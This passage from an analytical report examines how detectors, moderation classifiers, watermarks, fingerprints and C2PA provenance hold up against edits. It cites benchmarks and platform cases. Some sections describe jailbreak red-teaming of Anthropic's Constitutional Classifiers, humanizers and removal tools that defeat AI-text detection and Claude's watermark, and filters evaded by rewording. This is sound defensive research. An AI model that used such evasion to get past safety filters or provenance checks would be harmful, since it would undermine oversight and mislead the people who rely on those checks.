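Rewriting also makes it less clear what a detector should flag. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested detectors on text with three kinds of AI involvement, at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars flagged 94% of text that a model wrote directly, 83% after the same model rewrote it, and 15% of human text that a model had rewritten. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 91%, 78% and 31%. A low rate on rewritten human text is a failure if the rule forbids AI wording, but may be the right outcome if the rule concerns who supplied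 the ideas.

Commercial detectors can also err by flagging human writing that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after a light AI edit. Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. Yet detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been run through a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to look human. Students who use AI to polish their own work may therefore be more likely to be accused than those who disguise AI work.

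The newest systems do better in some tests. In one trial in *IdeaLens* (2026), a humanizer cut Pangram 4's detection rate only from 98% to 79%, but cut that of another detector, EditLens, from 90% to zero. The trial used long-form writing, which gives a detector more text to analyse than an abstract does. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading general-purpose language models now match specialised detectors, with almost no false positives. One of these models cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

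### Moderation across languages and spellings

A moderation classifier judges whether a message is harmful. Translating a threat leaves it as harmful as before but replaces the words the classifier has learned to recognise. Models trained on many languages can apply some of what they learn in one language to another, but they do this less well for languages with few training examples.

Suppose harmless messages have an average score of 0, harmful English messages 3, and harmful messages in a less common language 1.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages. It catches 75% of the harmful English messages but only 20% of the harmful messages in the less common language. If nine in ten harmful messages are in English, overall recall (the share of harmful messages caught) is still 69%, which hides the gap. A threshold of 0.83 for the less common language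 would raise its recall to 75%, but would also flag 20% of its harmless messages.

For text classifiers that refer uncertain cases to people, *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) advises operators to set thresholds and report results separately for each language. This requires software to identify the language first, and that software is less reliable for languages with little data.

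In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety classifiers in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. The best English score was 98.6 out of 100, which the paper calls a deceptive ceiling. The scores are F1, which combines missed content and false positives, so a lower score in another language does not show how much of the drop comes from misses. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual classifiers, reports the two errors separately. It highlights low false-positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful content, because a model that flags almost nothing will also have few false positives.

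Improving a classifier in English can make it worse in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks each version of its classifier on about 29,000 examples in 17 languages, and adjusts the mix of training data if English misses fall while false positives rise in this wider test. The examples are translated from English, so they provide little evidence about dialects, local slang or how native speakers phrase threats.

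Changing a text's spelling or encoding causes a different problem, because the characters change while the language and meaning stay the same. Software can reverse many of these changes before classification, as Shill and Nandi did for AI-text detectors. Filters around language models have also missed harmful requests and answers after changes to their wording or format. The error rates of AI-image detectors are a poor guide to image moderation, because nudity or violence remains visible even when re-saving an image erases the traces left by its generator.

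### Training on altered examples

Developers often respond by training the classifier on edited examples, much as SynthID's developers do for a watermark decoder. They compress, resize, translate or reword the examples and keep the original labels. This works only if the examples in both classes have been processed the same way. Grommelt and colleagues warn that random JPEG compression leaves a clue when the photographs were already JPEGs, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the AI-made pictures once.

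The largest recent trial for images is a public contest described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). The pictures came from 42 generators, and half of the test pictures had been through one to five random distortions. The winning team trained its classifier on distorted pictures of increasing difficulty and reached an AUC of 0.997 on clean pictures and 0.972 on distorted ones. Another team scored 0.995 on clean pictures but only 0.834 on distorted ones.

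Even the winner's small drop in AUC, from 0.997 to 0.972, matters when few false positives are allowed. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, the share of fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate falls from about 95% to about 65%. The runner-up also needed a lot of computing power. It combined two models with seven billion parameters each and processed 2.2 pictures a second on one high-end chip, so a million pictures would take more than five days.

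The organisers used different sets of distortions for training and testing, so the best results extend at least partly to unfamiliar edits. But one leading team studied the validation pictures and added three distortions to match them, which a platform facing unknown edits could not do. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that no training set can include every path a picture takes through social networks.

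In Pandey's tests, training on resized and recompressed pictures raised detection of enlarged images from 73% to 85%, but brought no gain on the web pictures in the Chameleon dataset. False positives on resized photographs roughly doubled. Evennou and Kijak's classifier for traces of watermark removal was also weak on some removal methods absent from its training.

For text, *CREST* (2025) tries to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. It groups the languages by similarity, chooses one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and trains on translations into them. This saves a great deal of translation, but a language that differs from the rest of its group may benefit less.

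Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) applies the approach to filters around a language model. The company generated training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, then added translated and reworded versions. The filters withstood varied attacks, including strategies that were not in the training data. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 ordinary conversations tested, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

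For the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to judge each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

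Judging whole exchanges took 50% more computation than the older design. The team then added a light first check that reuses the language model's internal calculations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This cut the computation by a factor of 40, which would put the added computation near 1% if the original 23.7% is the right starting point. The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts had managed this against an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools. These figures describe the whole system, so they do not measure the separate effect of translated and reworded examples.

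### No original to return to

When an edit makes a hash system miss a listed picture, the operator still has the original's hash. This is why McKeown could recover mirrored copies just by changing how he measured distance. A classifier's operator has no record of the item before the edit. Cleaning the input can undo some changes, but otherwise the operator has to retrain or replace the model, which can change how it classifies unrelated content.

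Disputes over classifier results are also harder to resolve than disputes over hash matches. An analyst with access to the listed picture can identify a false hash match by comparing the two images. When a detector flags a student's essay as AI-written, there is no second document to compare it with, and the detector's error rate on similar texts is not enough to establish whether this student used AI.

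## Tests of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints in combination

When sharing a file strips its signed metadata, a verifier may still find the record through a soft binding (a watermark or fingerprint). How much this helps depends on how often a single edit defeats the metadata, watermark and fingerprint together.

### What the signature covers

As imgkey's *assertions and claims* explains, the software that signs a C2PA record, or manifest, hashes each statement in it, lists the hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim. If someone later changes a word in a statement, the statement's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. Changing the claim to match would break the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

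The hard binding is a hash that extends this protection to the picture. The record usually sits inside the file, so a hash of the whole file would have to include itself. *c2pa 0.79.5*, a software toolkit for the standard, solves this by skipping listed ranges of bytes. The hash covers all the remaining bytes, so saving a photograph again at top quality breaks the binding, just as replacing a face would.

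Editing software that supports the standard deals with this by writing a new record for the new version. C2PA also has update manifests, which add or redact statements without changing the picture.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a file is authentic. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that a software signature shows only that an application received certain pixels and signed them, not that the pixels came from a camera's sensor. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators aren't required to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked, that forgers can replace timestamps without detection, and that approved validators sometimes give contradictory results. They conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals. These faults help forgers, but a validator can still detect that an ordinary edit has changed the file.

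### How the record disappears

If a program changes the pixels and copies the old record into the new file, the hashes won't match and a validator can report the mismatch. Most losses of the record leave no such evidence. A screenshot saves the displayed pixels in a new file without a record, and a format converter that doesn't support C2PA also writes a new file without one.

An image whose manifest has been removed looks the same as one that nobody ever signed. Stronger cryptography would not help, because there is no signature left to verify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a manifest as evidence of origin but draws no conclusion from its absence.

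### Finding the record again

A news agency that signs a photograph can keep a copy of the signed record in a repository. It can also embed a watermark containing the record's number in the photograph, or store a fingerprint of the photograph beside the record. A reader who has only a screenshot can then find the original record by decoding the number or searching the repository for the nearest fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints on C2PA's list of these soft-binding methods in September 2026.

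The recovered record still describes the original file. The screenshot's bytes do not match the hash in that record, and someone may have altered the picture before taking the screenshot. The C2PA specification therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

### Fingerprints in the October 2026 benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 35 fingerprinting methods and, separately, settings of 12 watermarking methods. They recommend only methods whose licences allow commercial use, which excludes some of the strongest fingerprints because their training data was licensed for non-commercial research.

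The image registry held 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. The team searched it for 2,000 registered photographs, each in its original form and after each of 35 edits, which made 72,000 queries. The edits covered compression, rescaling, cropping, other geometric changes, colour and noise, and overlays, plus two chains of edits that imitated social-media sharing and rephotographing a picture. The team set thresholds using unregistered photographs that had been through the same edits. At a false-match rate of one in ten million per pair, an unregistered picture should produce about 0.01 false matches against the whole registry.

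The table shows the share of queries for which each method ranked the right original first with a score above that threshold. The last column gives the results when near-copies were left in the collection.

| Method | Commercial use | Found, near-copies removed | Found, near-copies kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISC21 contest winner | No | 75.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | No | 71.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2, larger model | Yes | 65.0% | 19.9% |
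| DINOv2, smaller model | Yes | 61.2% | 19.2% |
| PDQ, all orientations | Yes | 54.6% | 22.3% |
| PDQ | Yes | 49.5% | 21.4% |
| ISCC, 256 bits | Yes | 45.8% | 0% |

DINOv2 is a general-purpose embedding, and ISCC is an international standard based on a perceptual hash. Nearly every method handled compression, rescaling and colour changes, but results differed widely after geometric edits. After a 15-degree rotation, PDQ ranked the right original first in 0% of cases. It also scored 0% after a crop that kept 70% of each side, while the smaller DINOv2 model scored 91% and SSCD 98%. Checking all orientations helps PDQ with flips and quarter turns, but not with a slight tilt.

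Those percentages for single edits were calculated without applying the threshold. The smaller DINOv2 model ranked the right original first for 87.7% of all queries, but that match also met the threshold for only 61.2%. In the other 26.5%, a human reviewer could find the right record at the top of the list, but an automatic service would have to reject it.

Overlays were the hardest case. When the team placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best method found 18% of the originals and the best usable method found 4%. An embedding of the whole screen describes both the picture and the interface around it.

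The near-copies affect the results more than the choice of method does. A catalogue may show the same artwork on phone cases for several models, and the test counted each case as a separate item. A threshold strict enough to tell them apart makes every method miss most of its true matches. A second check that compared local details of the two pictures didn't raise detection at the same false-match rate, because near-copies share those details too. A registry could group the variants under one entry, but it would then identify the artwork, not the particular file someone signed.

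For audio, the team registered 1,000 recordings in an index of 6,350 and applied 20 edits. With the threshold set to allow a false match in 1% of queries, Chromaprint, the usable method, found 70.4% of the edited recordings, and a music fingerprint with a restrictive licence found 86.2%. Chromaprint recognised every five-second excerpt but only 1% of recordings whose pitch was shifted by two semitones. CLAP, an embedding of what a recording sounds like, ranked 91% of the pitch-shifted recordings correctly but only 17% of the recordings with loud noise added.

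The video test was smaller, with 120 registered clips, 443 in the index and 24 edits. ISCC's video code found the most edited clips, at 65.2%. The thresholds were also meant to allow 1% false matches, but on new clips they allowed between 3.2% and 6.8%. These figures are rough because the negative examples came from only 20 clips in each half of the test, many from the same few films.

### Verifying a watermark or identifying a file

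Recovering a lost record usually requires reading the exact number in the watermark, which is harder than confirming a message the verifier already expects. PixelSeal, the image watermark with the best overall score, kept 98.8% of its bits after moderate JPEG compression. All 85 test pictures passed a check against the expected message, but only 31.8% of them returned all 256 bits correctly.

TrustMark uses some of its bits to correct errors, and at normal strength it recovered the exact number from every picture after the same compression. But after a crop that kept 70% of each side, only about 60% of its bits were correct, close to the 50% expected by chance. WAM, which looks for the mark in each part of a picture, still got 96.4% of its bits right after a crop that kept only half of each side.

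Error correction also causes false matches, because a decoder that repairs damaged messages will sometimes turn random bits into a valid message. TrustMark's variants reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures, counting a picture if any of four versions triggered the detector. Requiring at least 74 of the 100 bits to match the expected message eliminated all of these false matches. A lookup service has no expected message to compare against, but it can check whether the decoded number is in its registry. TrustMark's numbers have 61 bits, so a random one would almost never belong to a registered picture.

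AudioSeal kept 99.7% of its bits after ordinary MP3 compression. For video, PixelSeal and Video Seal both did well on average at their default strength, but each fell short on one of six clips. Doubling the strength fixed this but reduced picture quality somewhat. A much stronger Video Seal mark survived less well.

### The arithmetic of layers

If two layers miss a copy with probabilities a and b, the chance that both miss it is

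P(both miss) = a · P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

Two layers that each fail 30% of the time will both fail 9% of the time if their failures are independent (0.3 × 0.3). If the same edits defeat both, they can fail together 30% of the time, in which case the second layer catches nothing that the first one misses.

Real cases tend to lie between these limits. Suppose 20% of copies have had an edit that always defeats both layers, and each layer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each layer then misses 30% of all copies, and 21% get past both. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower this only to 20%. If three layers each missed 30% of copies independently, under 3% would get past all of them.

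Kazempourradi and colleagues measured the overlap by watermarking the registered files, editing them and testing both methods on the same edited copies. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of copies both methods would miss if their failures were independent.

| Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark succeeds | Fingerprint succeeds | Either succeeds | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
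| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images: TrustMark, smaller DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% | 31% | 15% |
| Images: TrustMark, PDQ | 62% | 49% | 64% | 36% | 19% |
| Images: TrustMark, ISC21 winner | 62% | 76% | 78% | 22% | 9% |
| Audio: AudioSeal, Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% | 29% | 25% |
| Video: Video Seal, ISCC | 92% | 62% | 92% | 8% | 3% |

When TrustMark and DINOv2 were used together, 31% of copies evaded both, about twice the rate expected if their misses were independent. DINOv2 missed 39% of all copies, but about 82% of those TrustMark had missed. A designer who multiplied the separate miss rates would greatly overestimate the benefit of adding DINOv2.

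Large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots and overlays onto another photograph defeated both TrustMark and DINOv2. For other edits, each method identified some copies that the other missed. TrustMark handled noise, added text and changes of perspective better, while DINOv2 did better with borders, meme layouts and a five-degree tilt. The gain from combining them therefore depends heavily on the mix of edits, and the 69% does not predict how many real copies a service would recover.

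Neither the AudioSeal watermark nor the Chromaprint fingerprint survived changes of pitch, tempo or speed. AudioSeal did much worse after these changes than after MP3 compression, because the edits were harsher and all 16 bits of its message had to be decoded correctly. For video, picture-in-picture defeated both the watermark and the fingerprint, and the fingerprint identified almost none of the videos that the watermark missed.

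The 92% for video overstates how often a service could find a lost record. The team counted a success when at least 167 of Video Seal's 256 bits matched the message it already expected. A service that didn't know which message to expect would have to compare the clip with every registered message. At up to one false match per million comparisons, a registry of a million messages could produce about one false match for each unmarked clip. Requiring roughly 174 matching bits would reduce this to about one false match per hundred unmarked clips, if the bits read from those clips behave like coin flips. The stricter threshold may lose few true matches, but the benchmark did not test it.

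A service that accepts either a watermark match or a fingerprint match also gets the false matches of both. Requiring both to match would reduce false matches, but with TrustMark and DINOv2 it would recover only 55% of the images.

### Layers that interfere with each other

Adding a watermark to an image can change its fingerprint. For 62.0% of watermarked images, the 64-bit ISCC code no longer matched the code of the unmarked original. The figure was 17.7% for SSCD, 5.7% for the smaller DINOv2 model and 0.3% for PDQ. ISCC trims plain borders before computing its code, and a faint mark on a white background can change how much it trims. When the registry held codes of the unmarked images, ISCC's detection of edited copies fell from 47% to 19%. A service that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore fingerprint the marked version it publishes.

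A soft binding can also attach a genuine record to the wrong picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues made small, calculated changes to unrelated pictures so that they matched registered ones. This worked far better against the copy-detection networks than against PDQ, even though those networks were the most robust to ordinary edits. The researchers advise services to present a match as a pointer to a possible record, never as proof of authenticity. They work for a company that develops provenance software, though it made none of the methods they tested.

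### Recovery without certainty

Young and colleagues listed 60 possible outcomes of checking a C2PA record, a watermark and a fingerprint in turn, and assessed how much confidence a verifier could place in each outcome. They assumed that an online service had created, marked and signed the file. Only 20 outcomes gave high confidence. The attached record was valid in 16 of them, and in the other four the watermark led to a stored record whose cryptographic hash matched the file exactly.

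The 60 outcomes are not equally likely, so a third of the outcomes does not correspond to a third of files. Every high-confidence outcome requires an exact hash match. A watermark can fully restore confidence when software has removed the record but left the content unchanged. If the software also recompressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the record, but the hashes differ and confidence stays low. Most of the recoveries in the benchmark involve edits like this.

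Young and colleagues give fingerprint matches the lowest confidence and recommend human review, even when the fingerprint leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. This seems too cautious, because an exact cryptographic match shows that the file is the same however the verifier found the record.

They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker ones to forensic specialists. This would protect the public from mistaken matches but also hide many correct ones. A reader who checks a recompressed news photograph might see no result even though its watermark leads to the right record.

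### When the signals disagree

A file can also carry a validly signed record that contradicts its watermark. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) made watermarked AI images with properly signed records that listed only ordinary editing. The records left out the AI origin, which C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose, so a validator that checked only the record would find nothing wrong.

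The proposed check reads both layers and compares the results. It correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including copies that had been compressed, lightly cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The test conditions were favourable, however, because all the images came from one generator, the check tested for one known watermark, and the edits were mild compared with many in the October benchmark.

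The procedure that Young and colleagues describe would miss this contradiction because it stops once the attached record proves valid. In their procedure, a valid record gives high confidence that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged, but not that the statements are true unless a trusted service both made and signed the file. For records from other signers, checking the watermark as well would provide useful evidence.

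When a watermark and a signed history disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is misleading. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats it as a reason for a reviewer to investigate. Young and colleagues describe someone who makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that a watermark detector will label it as AI-made. A detailed record can expose this by showing the original and the area that changed.

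Reviewers could rely on conflicts between metadata and watermarks only if false alarms were rare. In the combined benchmark, TrustMark's own detector reported a watermark in 2.7% of queries from unmarked, unregistered pictures. If one in a thousand pictures signed as photographs were AI-generated, a detector with that error rate would raise about 27 false conflicts for every real one. Nemecek and colleagues required 75% of the bits in a known 256-bit message to match, which would almost never happen with random bits.

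## What happens on real platforms

A laboratory tester makes every edited copy, so they know how many the detector missed. A platform can count only the copies that somebody eventually found, so its figures omit the most successful evasions. Outside auditors can avoid this problem by uploading their own files, but they see only what the platform displays and can't see what its software detected.

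### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shootings live on Facebook. Almost all the figures on what followed come from Facebook. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice-president, reports fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before Facebook removed the original video. The first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook's classifiers didn't flag the video. Rosen explains that such a classifier would need many similar videos to learn from, and that it could swamp reviewers if it also flagged video game footage.

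*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook then hashed the original so that its software could recognise similar-looking uploads. In the first 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million during upload and taking down about 300,000 after users had posted them. Roughly one known copy in five therefore got past the upload check. The hash's true miss rate could be higher or lower, because some of the 300,000 may have been posted before Facebook had a hash to compare them with, and the total leaves out any copy that nobody found.

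Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video. Rosen blames some of them on a core group who kept editing and re-uploading it to defeat detection. Other people made matching harder without meaning to when they filmed a television or computer screen with a phone or recorded their own screen, and so did websites that re-cut the footage into new formats. Many later copies had identifying details, such as a browser's bookmarks toolbar, that matched a copy shared on the forum 8chan. Rosen doesn't say how many of the 300,000 copies came from deliberate evasion, so it's unclear which group did more damage.

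The accidental variants also cause matching problems in laboratory tests. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, even the best fingerprint failed to match most pictures after they were screenshotted. Adding a title screen was enough to disrupt Facebook's video hash.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies share hashes, gives the same number of variants. Its *Industry Cooperation* (2019), published three days after the attack, states that members had shared fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct videos. This is hardly an independent count, because Facebook belongs to the forum and Sonderby's statement uses nearly the same words. Neither organisation explains how different two videos had to be to count as distinct. If the 800 variants account for all 1.5 million removals, each accounts for nearly 1,900 on average, so a platform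 could catch many copies by adding one new variant to its list.

During the response, Facebook also began using an experimental system that matched soundtracks. It could catch copies whose picture had changed too much for the visual hash but whose sound was the same. This is a sensible second layer because cropping or framing a video doesn't affect its audio. Audio matching would help less if the clip was filmed in a noisy room or had a newsreader talking over it. Facebook did not publish how many copies the audio system caught.

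GIFCT later extended its shared database to other formats. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* describes adding PDF files such as attackers' manifestos, and reports that the database holds about 280,000 distinct images, 90,000 distinct videos and 200 PDF items. GIFCT explains elsewhere that the database accepts both cryptographic and perceptual hashes.

Facebook's figures omit much of what a regulator would want to know. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* (2019) asks how many people engaged with the uploaded copies and how long they stayed online. The 4,000 views refer only to the original. Facebook also gave no figure for false matches, though it had less reason than usual to worry about them because it had banned even short excerpts in news reports. On platforms that allow such excerpts, the same technique can remove legitimate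 journalism, as Just Security warned in a separate article. YouTube, which at times received up to one copy per second, faced the same choice.

### Copyright matching on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with fingerprints of songs and films supplied by rights holders. In 2009 one user tested it by uploading 82 videos with altered versions of a single pop song. EFF, a digital-rights group, reported that Content ID recognised the song at every volume, even when it was almost inaudible, and through a good deal of background noise. It also caught slight changes in pitch and tempo, but consistently missed the song once the change reached about 5%, which for pitch is less than a semitone.

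Other results were harder to interpret. Content ID recognised camcorder recordings of the song made at 5 and 31 feet, but not one made at 12 feet. The tester uploaded only one file for each edit, so chance could easily have decided the cases near the threshold. Content ID also missed the song when its first 30 seconds were silent, but recognised an upload containing only the song's first 30 seconds. The tester concluded that the stored fingerprint covered only the opening, which would be a gap in the reference list rather than a weakness in the matching.

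The test is too old to show how Content ID performs today, but its result for pitch agrees with later laboratory work. In that work, pitch shifts defeated the Chromaprint fingerprint and every audio watermark that Wen and colleagues tested.

Google's own figures look much better. Its *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* counts 1,008,498,132 automatic Content ID claims between July and December 2023, and 3,723,117 claims that rights holders made by hand. Automatic detection accounted for 99.63% of claims. The miss rate could be higher than the remaining 0.37%, because a missed video is counted only if a rights holder finds it and decides to claim it. If rights holders claimed only one missed video in ten, the true miss rate would be about 3.6%. The manual claims also include very brief uses of a work, which Content ID can miss even when nobody is trying to evade it.

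Uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automatic claims and 0.97% of the manual ones. These percentages don't measure false matches, since many people with a good case may never file a dispute. With a billion automatic claims in six months, 0.42% is about 4.2 million disputes, which is more than the total number of manual claims.

Google acknowledges that some channels mirror or frame videos, change their colours or shift their pitch to avoid detection. It says Content ID must adapt to this without starting to match works that are merely similar. Edited videos that remain on YouTube are weak evidence that such edits work, because viewers cannot tell whether the edit prevented a match or Content ID recognised the video and the rights holder chose to leave it up. Lifehacker reports the critic Mike Rugnetta's view that uploaders' edits are mostly superstition.

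Changes in speed and pitch are common even where nobody is trying to evade detection, because many listeners enjoy sped-up or slowed-down songs. Pex, a company that sells music identification, tracked known songs on more than 20 platforms from January 2023 to January 2024. In *The state of modified audio*, Mills (2024) estimates that 19% of the recordings Pex identified had altered speed or pitch. The share on TikTok was 38%, up from about 25% the year before. *Speeding up…* (2024), from the rival vendor Audible Magic, puts the share at up to 50% of the music on platforms for user uploads, with a significant number of songs altered by 20% or more.

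Both vendors profit from the impression that altered music is a large problem, and they may be counting different things. Pex included speed changes of only 1%, which few listeners would notice. But each vendor's software had to recognise the altered songs to count them, so some commercial fingerprints evidently still match after changes that defeat Chromaprint. Neither count includes altered songs that the vendor's software missed.

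### Labels on AI-made uploads

Several audits have tested whether platforms detect the marks on AI-made files that nobody has tried to disguise. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested one clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The reporters confirmed that the clip had Content Credentials identifying it as AI-made, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "altered or synthetic", and only in the description, which viewers had to click to read.

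The test shows what happened to the file, but not what the platforms detected. YouTube probably read the credentials before discarding them, though it may have recognised the clip in another way. The other seven could also have recognised it without telling users. Meta and Pinterest had committed only to labelling images, not video.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the generator in its own app. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes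 use it only internally.

In a second audit in 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a file was labelled depended on the platform, the tool that made the file and the device used to upload it.

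Some of these failures began before the upload. Google had started adding C2PA metadata more consistently, but Meta did not appear to be adding it to images and videos from its meta.ai service. If a third of the test files came from a tool that attaches no metadata, a platform that relied on metadata alone could label at most two-thirds of them. Users can also lose the metadata by accident. The Decoder found that a Sora video lost its credentials when saved in one ordinary way but not in another.

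In the audits, between a third and most of the AI-made files went unlabelled even though nobody had cropped, mirrored or paraphrased them, whereas a miss in the laboratory means that an edit defeated the detector. A more robust watermark would not have helped unless the platform also checked for it and showed the result. In October 2025, OpenAI kept the detector for Sora's invisible watermark for internal use only.

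The audits tested only AI-made content, so they give no false-match rate, and a platform that labelled everything as AI-made would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also need camera photographs, including some with minor AI edits.

*几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes a test by reporters at the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, who generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms without declaring that they were AI-made. Every platform labelled the original pictures within ten minutes. After the reporters ran the same pictures through cheap commercial tools, the platforms no longer labelled them. The account gained followers within days, and one commenter asked how to buy the earrings.

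Experts told the newspaper that platforms mostly rely on metadata for their first check, because examining the pixels of every upload would be expensive and slow. One argued that a true hidden watermark would have survived the tools, but the test did not cover this. The article doesn't name the platforms or say how many pictures were tested, so an error rate can't be calculated from it. It does show that a labelling system that works well on unedited files can still fail when a user is willing to spend a few yuan.

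### Removers for Claude's watermark

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text on 2 August 2026, and tools advertised as removing the watermark appeared within days. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), a summary dated 13 August, mentions new websites, older services for evading AI detectors and a free program with over 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the tools stripped metadata or hidden characters. Removing the watermark would require rewriting the text, and the free program's developer, Guillaume Meyer, acknowledged that it could not yet do this.

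Stripping hidden characters from Claude's text doesn't remove its watermark, because Anthropic doesn't add any hidden characters. Stripping metadata can remove the Content Credentials from a picture or other file that Claude made, but pasted text has none. Many early users may therefore have thought they had removed a watermark that was still there.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* that by 19 August Meyer's program also rewrote the text. It had more than 14,000 stars by then, and US searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week. These numbers measure curiosity better than use, since developers often star projects they never run. The program does not guarantee that the mark is gone, but rewriting would probably often work, since paraphrasing hid the mark left by the published version of the same watermarking method in most of Huo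 and colleagues' test texts.

Some people want the mark removed for reasons other than passing off AI work as their own. Meyer told reporters that he supports attribution but objects to a mark that doesn't distinguish between text Claude wrote and text it only helped edit. Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark* makes a similar point and adds that no rule currently prevents people from removing the watermark.

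The market resembles the one that followed the release of Sora's app in October 2025, when websites offered to erase the visible logo from its videos. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reports that all three sites its journalists tried removed the logo. Customers could see whether those services worked, but buyers can't see whether a tool has removed an invisible pattern of word choices, so a useless tool can sell as well as an effective one. SC Media also warns of a security risk, because people are installing unfamiliar software whose main claim they can't verify.

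Anthropic has a free tool that lets anyone check a file for its Content Credentials. It still restricts its detector for text, though some businesses that must check their own output can now use it. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test a text for the mark in late November. The restriction makes it harder for evaders to test their edits, but it also prevents the public from checking the claims of Anthropic and of people who say they can remove the mark.

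Even Anthropic could not count successful watermark removals by running its detector on text from the web, because a passage that has lost its watermark gives the same result as one Claude never wrote. The company could generate its own passages, put them through removal tools and test the output. That would show how often the detector misses text from each tool, but not how many people use the tool.

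## Which invariances can be guaranteed

Testing a detector shows how it handles the edits it was tested on. A mathematical proof can cover every edit in a stated set, including ones nobody has tried, but not edits outside it. The strongest proofs cover a few edits that rearrange a picture without losing any of it. For larger sets, the proofs hold only when the edits do limited damage, or they depend on assumptions about what an attacker can compute.

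### Flips and quarter turns

A square picture has eight orientations, which are the four quarter turns and the mirror image of each. Any series of flips and turns ends in one of these eight, and another flip or turn can undo it, so the picture loses no detail.

This makes exact invariance possible with any hash. The software hashes all eight orientations of an upload, compares each with the stored hash and keeps the smallest distance,

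D(A, B) = min d(H(gA), H(B)),

where g runs through the eight orientations. If someone uploads a mirrored copy of A, the software produces the same eight pictures in a different order, so D stays exactly the same. This works even if the hash itself is as sensitive to mirroring as PDQ. In practice, an editing program often recompresses the mirrored copy when it saves it, and against that extra change the system has only the hash's ordinary tolerance.

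The extra comparisons produce extra false matches. If one comparison in ten million gives a false match, an unrelated upload checked against a million entries produces 0.1 false matches on average. Checking eight orientations can raise that average to 0.8. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match then rises from about 10% to 55%.

A slightly stricter threshold can bring the false-match rate back down. If the distances between unrelated PDQ hashes follow the normal curve assumed earlier, lowering the threshold by about three bits makes a false match eight times rarer. Three bits is a small loss for a 256-bit hash. This fits with the October 2026 benchmark, where PDQ recovered more edited pictures with all orientations than with one, at the same false-match rate.

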